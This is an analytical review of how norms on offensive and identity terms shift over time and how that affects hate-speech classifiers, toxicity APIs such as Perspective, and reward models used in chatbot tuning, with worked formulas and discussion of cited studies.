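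Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) write in *HALTT* that models tend to classify words that are now purely offensive as having always been so. They attribute this to training on recent web text and tuning under modern moderation policies. They take the claim from a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues and don't measure it themselves, but they designed their method around it.

Their aim was to list English words that acquired a hateful sense while keeping an ordinary one, as "snowflake" did. They began with nine existing collections of offensive words and narrowed them down:

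| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge the nine collections | 21,263 |
| Drop very short words, plurals and words without a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both an offensive and a neutral sense that occur in old newspapers and recent posts | 2,503 |
| Judge the definitions with the word hidden | 522 |
| Compare an early 20th-century view with a modern one | 23 |
| Check by hand | 19 |

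The step that hides the words is the masked-definition method. Franzese and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all the Wiktionary definitions of a word, without the word itself or any dates. They asked whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not. For "snowflake", the model would see a definition about ice crystals and another about people who take offense too easily, and should answer yes. Because the word is missing, the model can't rely on how people use it now. The method was sensitive to changes in the input. When the researchers added example quotations to the definitions, the model kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words.

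Masking keeps today's associations out of the judgment, but it can't show when a word changed. To find that out, Franzese and colleagues had two larger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, pick out the offensive words once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. Words picked out in only one of the two roles became candidates.

Answers from two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and answers from one run of each of the two models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its answers and kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools. They then read the definitions and some examples of each word in use, and removed four, including "troll" and "yahoo".

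That instability may be the most interesting result for our question, because the ten attempts should have agreed much more if the Gemini models had clearly learned which words were acceptable in 1910. But picking words from a list of hundreds while playing a character is a hard task, and the same models might do better on one word at a time.

The 19 words are too few to grade a model precisely. If a model got 15 right, or 79%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 91%. Five of the 19 were control words that the researchers had chosen in advance as clear examples of change. The procedure recovered all five, which is some evidence that it works, but only the other 14 were new finds.

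The list also covers only English, and all 19 words moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this one-way shift to their sources, since the editors of old newspapers mostly kept slurs out of print, while the modern posts include extremist forums. The list therefore can't be used to test whether a model knows that a group has reclaimed a slur. It also leaves out words that became unacceptable without gaining a new meaning, because the method looks for words with two senses. "Retarded" is on the list because it has both a clinical sense and an insulting one. A phrase like "colored people" would be hard to find this way because its meaning hasn't changed since it was polite.

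### A test that would isolate drift

To measure drift, researchers would need to judge one fixed model by the norms of two dates. They would turn off its web search, ask it questions that don't contain the terms in dispute, and save the answers. Raters would then score the same answers against the standard in force when training ended and against a later one. If F(t) is the share of saved answers that fail the standard of date t, then

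lag at training = F(end of training)

drift after training = F(later date) − F(end of training)

The answers are identical both times, so any difference in ratings must come from the change in the norm, unless the raters became stricter in the meantime. To prevent this, the same people should apply both standards in one sitting, without knowing which is newer. Some terms whose standing hasn't changed would serve as a check.

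The renaming of PCOS to PMOS on May 12, 2026, would suit such a test. If asked what might cause irregular periods and excess hair growth, an open model that finished training in April would probably mention PCOS. That answer would pass by April's standard but fail by a strict reading of June's. Because the renaming was official, a few questions would be enough to show the jump from passing to failing.

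A gradual change takes far more data to detect. Suppose the standard is what people actually write, and a term falls from 30% of new documents to 25% in two years, roughly the pace of the addiction terms. Researchers would need about 1,250 documents from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level.

The earlier standard also has to come from records made at the time. Tan and colleagues got opposite results from two ways of tracking discouraged terms in code. When they took the terms that survive in today's code and looked up when each first appeared, the terms seemed to have become 2.7 times as common, but this method misses any term that has since been removed. When they rebuilt 169 projects as they stood at the end of each year, the terms had become about 47% rarer since 2019. For words about people, archived style guides and dated surveys would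 avoid this problem better than asking raters what they remember.

Users also change their wording as terms drift, and saved answers would not show how a model handles the new wording. After a renaming, people start asking about "PMOS", and a frozen model may not recognize the name or may mistake it for something else. A second set of questions in the newer wording would show how often that happens.

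Wang and colleagues, Hackl, Kim and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues each judged their models by a single standard, so their results can't separate drift from lag. But physicians could rescore the September 2024 answers from Wang and colleagues' 14 models against 2026 guidance, and the change in scores would show how far the standard had moved away from those models. This wouldn't require access to the models, which matters because developers withdraw old versions.

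## Do offensive-language classifiers lose accuracy as usage moves, and what happens when they are updated?

Offensive-language classifiers are easier to test for drift than chatbots because posts and comments carry dates. Researchers can train a classifier on text from one period, then measure its accuracy on text from the next without updating it. In their summary of such tests, Franzese and colleagues report that accuracy consistently drops sharply on text written long before or after the training data. But a classifier can also lose accuracy because people have started arguing about something new, even if every word is as acceptable as before, so researchers need to know the cause of each loss as well as its size.

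### New topics and old classifiers

In 2018, Italian researchers launched a website that maps hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter, using a classifier trained on tweets from 2017 to label new ones every day. To see how long such a classifier stays useful, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score fell by 0.23 for a neural language model for Italian and by 0.28 for a simpler statistical classifier.

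The tweets' topics changed from month to month. In late 2018 many were about a United Nations pact on migration, and in January 2019 many were about the rescue ship *Sea-Watch*, which the Italian government refused to let into port. Training on more recent months reduced the loss of accuracy. Adding older tweets to the recent ones made the neural model worse, and Florio and colleagues estimate that its training data should be no more than about six months old.

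Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, including 16,850 that its moderators rejected. They split the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks. Scores were especially low on comments from March to June 2020, when words like "lockdown" were new to any classifier trained before the COVID-19 pandemic.

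Some of the later comments may just have been harder to judge. In a second test, a classifier trained on comments from before the test period fell from 0.66 in November 2019 to 0.47 in June 2020. A comparison classifier trained on comments from the whole 20 months also fell, from 0.69 to 0.57. This drop was about two thirds as large, although only a third of its training comments came from the test period.

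Justen and colleagues distinguish *virtual drift*, in which the incoming comments change but moderators would still judge any given comment as before, from *real drift*, in which the moderators' judgment changes. A new norm on a term is real drift, but they think virtual drift is more likely in comment moderation. One of their results supports this. Classifiers trained on later comments did almost as well on older comments as on those from their own period. If the moderators had changed their standard, those classifiers should have had trouble with the older decisions, whereas new vocabulary mainly affects classifiers that have never seen it.

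Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared five collections of posts in four languages. For each one, they trained a classifier on a random selection of posts and tested it on the rest, then trained another on the earlier posts and tested it on the latest. The loss is the difference between the two scores:

| Posts | Period covered | Loss of macro F1 |
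|---|---|---|
| English tweets (sexism and racism) | 33 months | 0.17 |
| Italian tweets (immigrants, Roma and Muslims) | 26 months | 0.10 |
| Spanish tweets (hate speech) | 10 months | 0.01 |
| Chinese posts (sexism) | 8 years | 0.01 |
| English tweets (general abuse) | 10 days | 0.005 |

The Chinese posts cover by far the longest period, yet classifiers lose very little accuracy on them. Their collectors searched for general terms such as "feminism", so the topics changed little.

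The English tweets on sexism and racism came partly from searches for an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and most of the abusive tweets in the latest part attacked its contestants. A classifier trained on earlier tweets could not identify "Kat" as a woman on television. The best classifier caught 40% of the abusive tweets in the latest part, compared with 84% in the random test. This drop could happen without any change in how acceptable people found a word. When Jin and colleagues removed topic words from the tweets, the best classifier's performance loss shrank from 0.13 to 0.10, and they concluded that most of the losses came from changes of topic.

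### Twenty models and six years of Reddit

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models have the same problem. They had 20 models classify English-language Reddit posts as respectful or toxic. The posts dated from 2017 to 2022 and came from a Singaporean collection. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, several sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 and two commercial moderation services.

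GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Its F1 on the other posts stayed between 0.74 and 0.76. Most of the models got worse on hateful posts and better on the rest. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations and miss newer ones, giving the example of "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that became a political insult.

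Drift after training can't explain this decline, at least for GPT-4o, because its training data runs to October 2023, later than every post in the test. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, and about four fifths of its decline on hateful posts had happened by the 2021 posts.

A change in the share of hateful posts is a better explanation. The paper doesn't list that share by year, but it can be calculated from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, which never labeled any post toxic. The F1 of such a classifier on non-hateful posts is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the non-hateful share of all posts. The scores imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 30% in 2022.

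F1 on hateful posts falls with that share even if the classifier stays exactly as good. If h is the share of hateful posts, r is the fraction of them that a classifier catches, and f is the fraction of other posts that it wrongly flags, then

F1 = 2hr / (h(1 + r) + (1 − h)f)

GPT-4o's scores for 2017 fit r = 0.80 and f = 0.30. If we keep both fixed and lower h from 0.50 to 0.30, F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.64. So about three quarters of the decline would have happened even if GPT-4o had judged posts equally well in both years. Working back from its scores for 2022 gives a similar picture:

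| GPT-4o on Reddit posts | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| F1 on other posts | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hateful posts it caught (estimate) | 80% | 80% |
| Other posts it wrongly flagged (estimate) | 30% | 36% |

GPT-4o caught about the same fraction of hateful posts in both years, so it is unlikely to have been missing new insults. It did flag more innocent posts. Its F1 score on hateful posts stayed steady when it should have risen to about 0.78 as those posts became more common, which hides the change. The increase in false flags could still be chance, because the 2017 results seem to rest on only about 120 posts. That estimate comes from several models' published scores, which correspond to whole numbers of posts if the sample was that size.

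Changes in the proportions of labels don't explain every loss of accuracy over time. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, rebalanced their data so that each year had the same mix of labels, and their classifiers still became less accurate as the time between training and test data grew. The losses were smaller for book reviews than for social media, where language varies more. Their three datasets each covered 6 to 19 years, but none of the tasks was about offensive language.

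In the second experiment in *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair are identical except that the second uses a word that was new or had a new sense between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences mean the same, so a classifier should give them the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9%.

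It isn't clear how much of this is due to the words being new. The experiment didn't compare them with ordinary synonyms, and a model that changes its label for "doomscrolling" might also change it for any other substitution. GPT-3.5's early cutoff allows a partial check. It changed its label on 12% of the pairs with words from 2020, 22% with words from 2021 and 12% with words from 2022, so it didn't change its label more often for the words it was least likely to have seen. Most of the new words also aren't insults, so the results don't show whether a model would recognize a new slur.

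Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared models' results in both experiments with their scores on four standard benchmarks, which are fixed test sets without dates. They report that models with high benchmark scores tended to do no better, or even worse, on the dated tests. The eight correlations range from −0.31 to 0.19, and seven are negative. But with only 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so they don't establish that the relationship is negative.

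The paper's correlations for the Reddit experiment are also hard to reconcile with its own score tables. Ranking the 20 models by their average Reddit scores and by their benchmark scores gives correlations of about 0.66 to 0.75, so by this measure, models that do well on the old benchmarks usually do well on the dated posts too. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its advice to test classifiers on dated material is still sensible, but its evidence that the usual benchmarks mislead people is weak.

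### Missed insults and false alarms

An outdated classifier can miss a word that has become an insult or wrongly flag a slur that its targets have reclaimed. A single F1 score does not distinguish between these errors.

There is little direct evidence of missed insults. The abusive tweets that Jin and colleagues' classifiers missed were mostly about unfamiliar people, and often contained no slur. A more relevant 2022 study by Barbara McGillivray and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues describe, used a list of words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020. These changes affected how well classifiers detected abuse, and taking them into account improved detection even with a smaller and older set of training posts. This suggests that a short, current word list can partly compensate for outdated training data.

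The Italian classifiers tended instead to flag tweets that weren't hateful. Over the six months, they caught a growing share of the hateful tweets but also raised more false alarms, so their precision fell. Part of that fall again came from hateful tweets becoming less common, which lowers precision even if a classifier's error rates stay the same.

There is much more evidence of false alarms on reclaimed words. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs against Black people, gay people or women. They asked 21 members of the targeted groups how each post used the slur and whether they would report the post as hate speech. The annotators answered the second question twice, first assuming the poster belonged to the targeted group and then assuming the poster didn't.

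The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, Google's widely used service for rating how toxic a text is. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' answers better when they imagined an outsider as the author. In effect, it scored a gay man's joke about himself much as readers would rate the same words from an outsider. The exception was the slur against women, which has become common in advertising and even in restaurant names.

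In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran eight other systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose models, on the same posts. None reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The audit, published in November 2026, used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 that were then about two years old, so current models may do better.

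The annotators also disagreed with each other a lot. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and only 0.06 for the one against Black people. The eight systems also did worst on the slur against Black people. Some of the posts they were marked wrong on are therefore ones on which the community has no settled view, and a perfectly up-to-date classifier would be marked wrong on those too. The sample of annotators was small, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people who work in AI.

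People had reclaimed all three words long before developers trained any of the systems, so these false alarms aren't drift. They could be lag, if the training labels came from people who treated every use of a slur as an attack. But much of the problem is that a post on its own often doesn't show who wrote it, and retraining on newer posts won't fix that. Errors on reclaimed words are therefore harder to fix than errors on new insults, for which a list of words may be enough.

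### When the scorer changes

The obvious way to keep a classifier current is to retrain it, and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw did so for years with Perspective API, a free service it launched in 2017. Perspective gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where toxic means roughly rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and *The New York Times* used it to help moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without telling users, and didn't let them go back to an earlier version.

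Researchers relied on Perspective's scores as if they were fixed. RealToxicityPrompts, published in 2020, is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web with their Perspective scores. Other researchers gave these openings to language models and used Perspective to score how toxic the continuations were.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same openings with the service in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxic, had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.) Roughly 10,000 openings had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way.

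The updates also reordered a public ranking. HELM, a project that compares language models on many tests, ranked 37 models by how often Perspective rated their text toxic. HELM had scored each model when that model was added, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved texts in April 2023, when the ranking was about six months old, and found that 13 models got new values and 24 positions changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic.

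### Did norms change, or did the tool improve?

A falling toxicity count could mean either that people had become more tolerant of certain words or that the old version had been wrong. Pozzobon and colleagues list the ten openings whose scores changed most in each direction, and these point clearly to corrected errors. One sentence that begins "Arthropods are invertebrate animals", which presumably was never offensive, went from toxic to non-toxic as its score fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Others mentioned Bitcoin, an Indian technology company, or an Indonesian football club whose name includes the word "Semen". The old version had apparently given high scores to unfamiliar names and technical terms.

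The changes in the other direction look similar. Most of the ten openings that went from non-toxic to toxic contain an obscenity inside a longer or oddly spelled word. These obscenities were just as rude in 2020, but the old version missed them.

The most extreme changes may not be typical of all 10,000, however. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the openings no longer rated toxic. Either explanation could account for this. Jigsaw's early tests had shown that the model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic just because it named an identity, and fixing that error would lower the scores of many harmless sentences about race or sex. But the newer training labels could also have come from raters who were less easily offended.

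A shift in norms is unlikely to be the main cause, because the change was so fast. If the number of toxic openings had fallen at a steady rate over those two and a half years, it would halve in under three years. That is close to the fastest recorded changes for single words, such as the switch from "Negro" to "Black" in survey questions, and a shift in norms would have had to affect thousands of unrelated sentences at once. People could settle the question by reading a random sample of the changed openings and marking those that the old version had misjudged by the standards of 2020.

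A changing scorer makes drift hard to measure. If a developer had scored the same frozen model with Perspective in 2020 and again in 2023, its toxicity would probably have seemed to fall, even if nobody's opinion of its words had changed. A frozen scorer avoids this problem but gradually becomes outdated. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time and publishing the date. For rankings like HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, the old results need rescoring too.

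### The end of Perspective API

Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and says it will not help users move to another one.

To find out how much research depended on the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, searched for papers that used or studied it, and found 241:

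| What the paper did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other systems for detecting abuse | 83 |
| Evaluated language models with it | 61 |
| Measured online discussion with it | 50 |
| Filtered training text with it | 29 |
| Criticized the tool itself | 18 |

Many of these papers used the toxicity score for things it was never meant to measure, such as hate speech or political incivility. In one test on tweets by members of the U.S. Congress, Perspective's F1 against human judgments of incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold the researchers chose. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it, so results from different years weren't comparable. Researchers could see that the service flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, but they couldn't find out why, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labeled the training data or what instructions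 the labelers had.

Hartmann and colleagues worry most about developers using the same tool to filter a language model's training data and to evaluate the trained model. Like C4's blocklist, a filter based on Perspective removes friendly uses of reclaimed words, along with a disproportionate amount of other writing by gay and Black authors. If Perspective is then used to score a model trained on the remaining text, the same errors affect the score, so it can't show what the filter removed. This argument is based on known biases, and Hartmann and colleagues didn't measure the effect in any particular model. They also note that critics know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

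Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. They can't recover earlier versions' scores from the archive, so it won't help them work out which version a 2021 paper used.

The likely replacements for Perspective have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and its users call a model labeled "latest", which OpenAI can replace at any time. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open model such as Meta's Llama Guard, but its definition of hateful content is part of a written policy in the prompt. If someone edits that policy without recording the change, the scores can shift as they did with Perspective, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

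## Do reward models go out of date?

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training and is usually not used after release, so its age doesn't affect a chatbot that is already in public use. Age matters when a developer trains a new chatbot with an old reward model, or fits a new reward model to old ratings. Any drift since people gave those ratings then becomes part of the new chatbot's lag at training.

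Researchers reuse old ratings. In 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better one. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) trained new reward models on it, and *Value Drifts* (2025) used it to tune language models. New ratings are expensive, so companies are also tempted to reuse old ones. In the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues warn that human ratings "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve". Outsiders can rarely check whether a company's ratings are outdated. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that they know little even about who rated the answers in most collections.

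### How choices become scores

A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a number r and assumes that

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero is a coin toss, and a gap of 2.2 means that the first answer wins nine times in ten.

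The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, r, instead of text. Training adjusts its weights to minimize the average of −ln σ(r of the winner − r of the loser). If raters compare many pairs of answers that differ only in a term, and prefer the one with term A 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two values of r is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

This formula has no term for when a rater made a choice, so it treats a disagreement caused by a five-year gap between ratings the same as one between ratings made on the same afternoon. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls information that affects the choices but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". The paper proves that Bradley–Terry fitting combines choices across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

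This can have odd results when the preferred term has changed more than once. Suppose that the earliest 40% of ratings rank the oldest of three terms first, the middle one second and the newest last. Another 20%, from a later period, rank the middle term first and the oldest last. The most recent 40% rank the newest term first and the oldest last. The middle term then beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the highest score, even though only 20% of the ratings put it first and recent raters prefer the newest term.

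### How scores shape a chatbot

When developers tune a language model to score well, they add a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from where it started, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, explains. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the formula for the ideal result of this tuning. For two answers that differ only in whether they use term A or term B, it comes down to

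odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a small β, the scores dominate. With no penalty at all, the model always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues use the example of raters who split 51% to 49%: the tuned model would then follow the 51% every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that this "preference collapse" falls hardest on groups with few raters in the data. People who object to a name for their own group are often in exactly that position.

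### When most of the ratings are old

Suppose that a community turns against term A and adopts term B. A developer has a collection of comparisons between the two, of which 80% predate the change and favor A nine times in ten. The other 20% follow the change and favor B nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model fitted to this collection would favor A about three to one, although nine in ten current raters reject it. Averaging over old training text has a similar effect on the language model.

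One remedy is to give older comparisons less weight, for instance by multiplying a comparison's weight by a factor γ (gamma) for every month of its age. If the old comparisons are 24 months old and the rest are new, each old one has the weight w = γ^24, and

preference for A = (0.72w + 0.02) / (0.8w + 0.2)

The table shows this preference for two values of γ, and what a chatbot would do after tuning if it had started out using both terms equally:

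| Monthly factor | Weight of an old comparison | Preference for A | Chatbot's use of A, β = 1 | Chatbot's use of A, β = 0.1 | Chatbot's use of A, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 1.00 | 74% | 74% | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 53% | 53% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.93 | 0.18 | 43% | 43% | 6% | 0% |

Choosing a factor of 0.95 or 0.93 hardly matters with β = 1, but with a weak penalty it determines which word the chatbot uses. The old and new comparisons have equal total weight at a factor of about 0.944, but a developer can calculate that threshold only by knowing when the norm changed.

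The chatbot's starting point matters too. If old training text has left it using A three times as often as B, then even the reward model in the bottom row, with β = 1, brings its use of A down only from 75% to 69%. Xiao and colleagues found that starting preferences can be very lopsided. When they had Llama-2-7B write two answers to the same question, it usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were milder. (Differences in length may explain much of this, so two answers that differ by a single word should be less extreme.)

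A different proposed penalty makes the tuned model reproduce the raters' proportions. That seems fair for matters of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee. It is less attractive for a word that has become insulting, because few people would be happy with a chatbot that used it in 43% of its answers.

In practice, ratings may have less influence than the formula suggests. *Value Drifts* tuned models on HH-RLHF and another popular collection, using three methods, and tracked their stances on topics such as abortion. The tuning hardly changed the stances the models already had from earlier training on example conversations. If word choice behaves the same way, replacing outdated ratings with current ones would have a limited effect.

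### Discounting old ratings

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and tune the language model on the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO. The chatbot still learns from the comparisons, so old ones can mislead it in the same way. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted this method to preferences that change over time. Their version, non-stationary DPO, makes the following sum over all comparisons as small as possible:

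Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) ln σ(h)

Here t is the time step at which the rater chose, T is the present, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity h measures how far tuning has moved the model towards the winning answer:

h = τ ln(p_new(winner) / p_old(winner)) − τ ln(p_new(loser) / p_old(loser))

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after tuning, and τ plays the role of β. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

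The paper also proves a guarantee, though only for a simplified kind of model. It limits how far the tuned model's expected reward, by present-day preferences, can fall short of the best achievable. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B is a cap on how much preferences changed over the whole period. Standard results for unchanging preferences shrink as n^(−1/2). Halving the limit therefore takes four times as many comparisons if preferences stay put, and sixteen times as many if they move. The proof also needs some comparisons from every time step, and it uses B to set γ. A developer would have to know in advance roughly how much norms had moved, which is a lot to ask.

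Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama-2-7B, using sets of comparisons that change over 100 time steps. They measured how often the tuned model ranked two unseen answers in line with present-day preferences. In one test, preferences on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt didn't help ordinary DPO much.

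In another test, one existing reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain step and a different one did so afterwards. When the switch came at step 81, only the newest 20% of comparisons reflected present preferences. With a γ of 0.95 per step, those comparisons carry about 65% of the total weight, which helps explain why the method worked. When the switch was recent and most preferences had reversed, non-stationary DPO led the other method by as much as 20 percentage points. With weaker shifts the two did about equally well, and non-stationary DPO did no worse when preferences didn't change.

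All of this drift was synthetic. The researchers assigned the time steps, and nobody in the experiments changed their mind. *PEARL* (2026), a more recent method, also relies on simulation. In one of its tests, 75% of users reverse their preferences over the first three of ten rounds and then keep the new ones. *PEARL* leaves out drift that never stops, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. That assumption may fit pollsters' quick switch from "Negro" to "Black", but it poorly describes addiction terms that were still becoming less common after ten years.

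### Change or noise?

People sometimes give different answers to the same question for no good reason, but discounting assumes that when new ratings differ from old ones, the new ones are better evidence of what people want. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's answers change in this way by asking them to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

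On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. This instability also made them harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse over time.

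No norm about kidneys changed in those two weeks. If a developer had discounted the early sessions, some of what looked like up-to-date preferences would have been noise. This risk is greatest for terms that rarely come up. Suppose a collection has 50 comparisons between terms A and B, of which 40 are two years old and ten are new, and 60% of people have favored A throughout. By chance, the 50 comparisons will favor B about 6% of the time. Discounting older comparisons by a monthly factor of 0.93 raises this to about 15%, because the result then depends mostly on the ten new comparisons.

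With enough raters, random reversals mostly cancel out, but a shared tendency does not. Many participants relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them, such as the number of years a patient would gain. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell which from the choices alone. They consider discounting appropriate for genuine changes of mind and noise-resistant methods for the rest, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

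Something similar could happen with terms. A tired rater might stop noticing vocabulary and judge answers by their length or accuracy. Recent ratings would then show a weaker objection to an outdated word, and a method that discounts old ratings would treat this as a sign that the word had become more acceptable. This is speculation, since the study was about hypothetical patients and lasted days, while norms on terms usually take years to change. Asking raters for reasons would help here too, because a comment such as "patient groups object to this word" is much better evidence of a changed norm than many unexplained ratings.

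### Relabeling and written rules

A developer often doesn't need to infer a change from ratings, because a legislature or professional body has announced it. The developer can then judge the old comparisons again by the new standard. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* did this automatically for HH-RLHF. For each comparison, its system picked the five most relevant rules from a larger set and used them to choose the better answer. The aim was safer answers rather than better vocabulary, but the same approach could apply a current style guide.

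Neither relabeling nor discounting old comparisons can teach a reward model about words that don't appear in the answers being compared. For example, polycystic ovary syndrome was renamed PMOS in 2026, so no pair of answers from 2022 mentions the new name. Teaching the reward model to score that name well requires writing new answers that use it.

Mu and colleagues avoid storing the rules in comparisons at all. During tuning, a second language model checks each answer against simple statements, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. The results go straight into the reward:

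total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is usually the probability that statement i is true of the answer, and wᵢ is its weight. To get the checking prompts right, the researchers labeled just 518 answers by hand. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, this method scored 97.1 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for a version trained on human ratings.

Staff could add a statement such as "the answer uses a discouraged name for a disability", though the paper tested only how models respond to unsafe requests. Rewriting a rule is much faster than collecting thousands of ratings. Judging accurately whether the statement is true of an answer takes a capable model, since accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest. That model doesn't update either, so giving it a list of discouraged terms would be safer than relying on what it learned in training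 about which terms are outdated.

### How reward models score words for people

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on reward models and vocabulary. The researchers had ten leading open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model, built on Google's Gemma, gave its highest score, 4.6, to "LOVE". Near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes, were "blacks" at −9.25 and "negroes" at −9.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between those last two scores is only a 59% to 41% preference for "blacks". A model built on Meta's Llama scored "homosexuals" lower than "jihadists".

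We can't tell from these scores which word the models would favor in an ordinary sentence, because no name for a group of people is a sensible answer to the question. But a second test suggests that outdated vocabulary isn't the main problem. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with those of 12,515 users of a website. "Black people" came about 200th with the users and 6,591st on average with the models. The users aren't a representative sample, but the gap is very large. The phrase is current, so its age can't explain the low score. The researchers suspect that names of groups appear too often in the answers that raters rejected as harmful, and that the models learned to mark down the names themselves.

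The researchers also found that most of the models gave higher scores to more common words, even for the question about the worst thing ever. This could be partly because common words tend to be more positive. When the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained clear in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". A newly adopted name is rare at first, so a reward model might give it a lower score for that reason alone.

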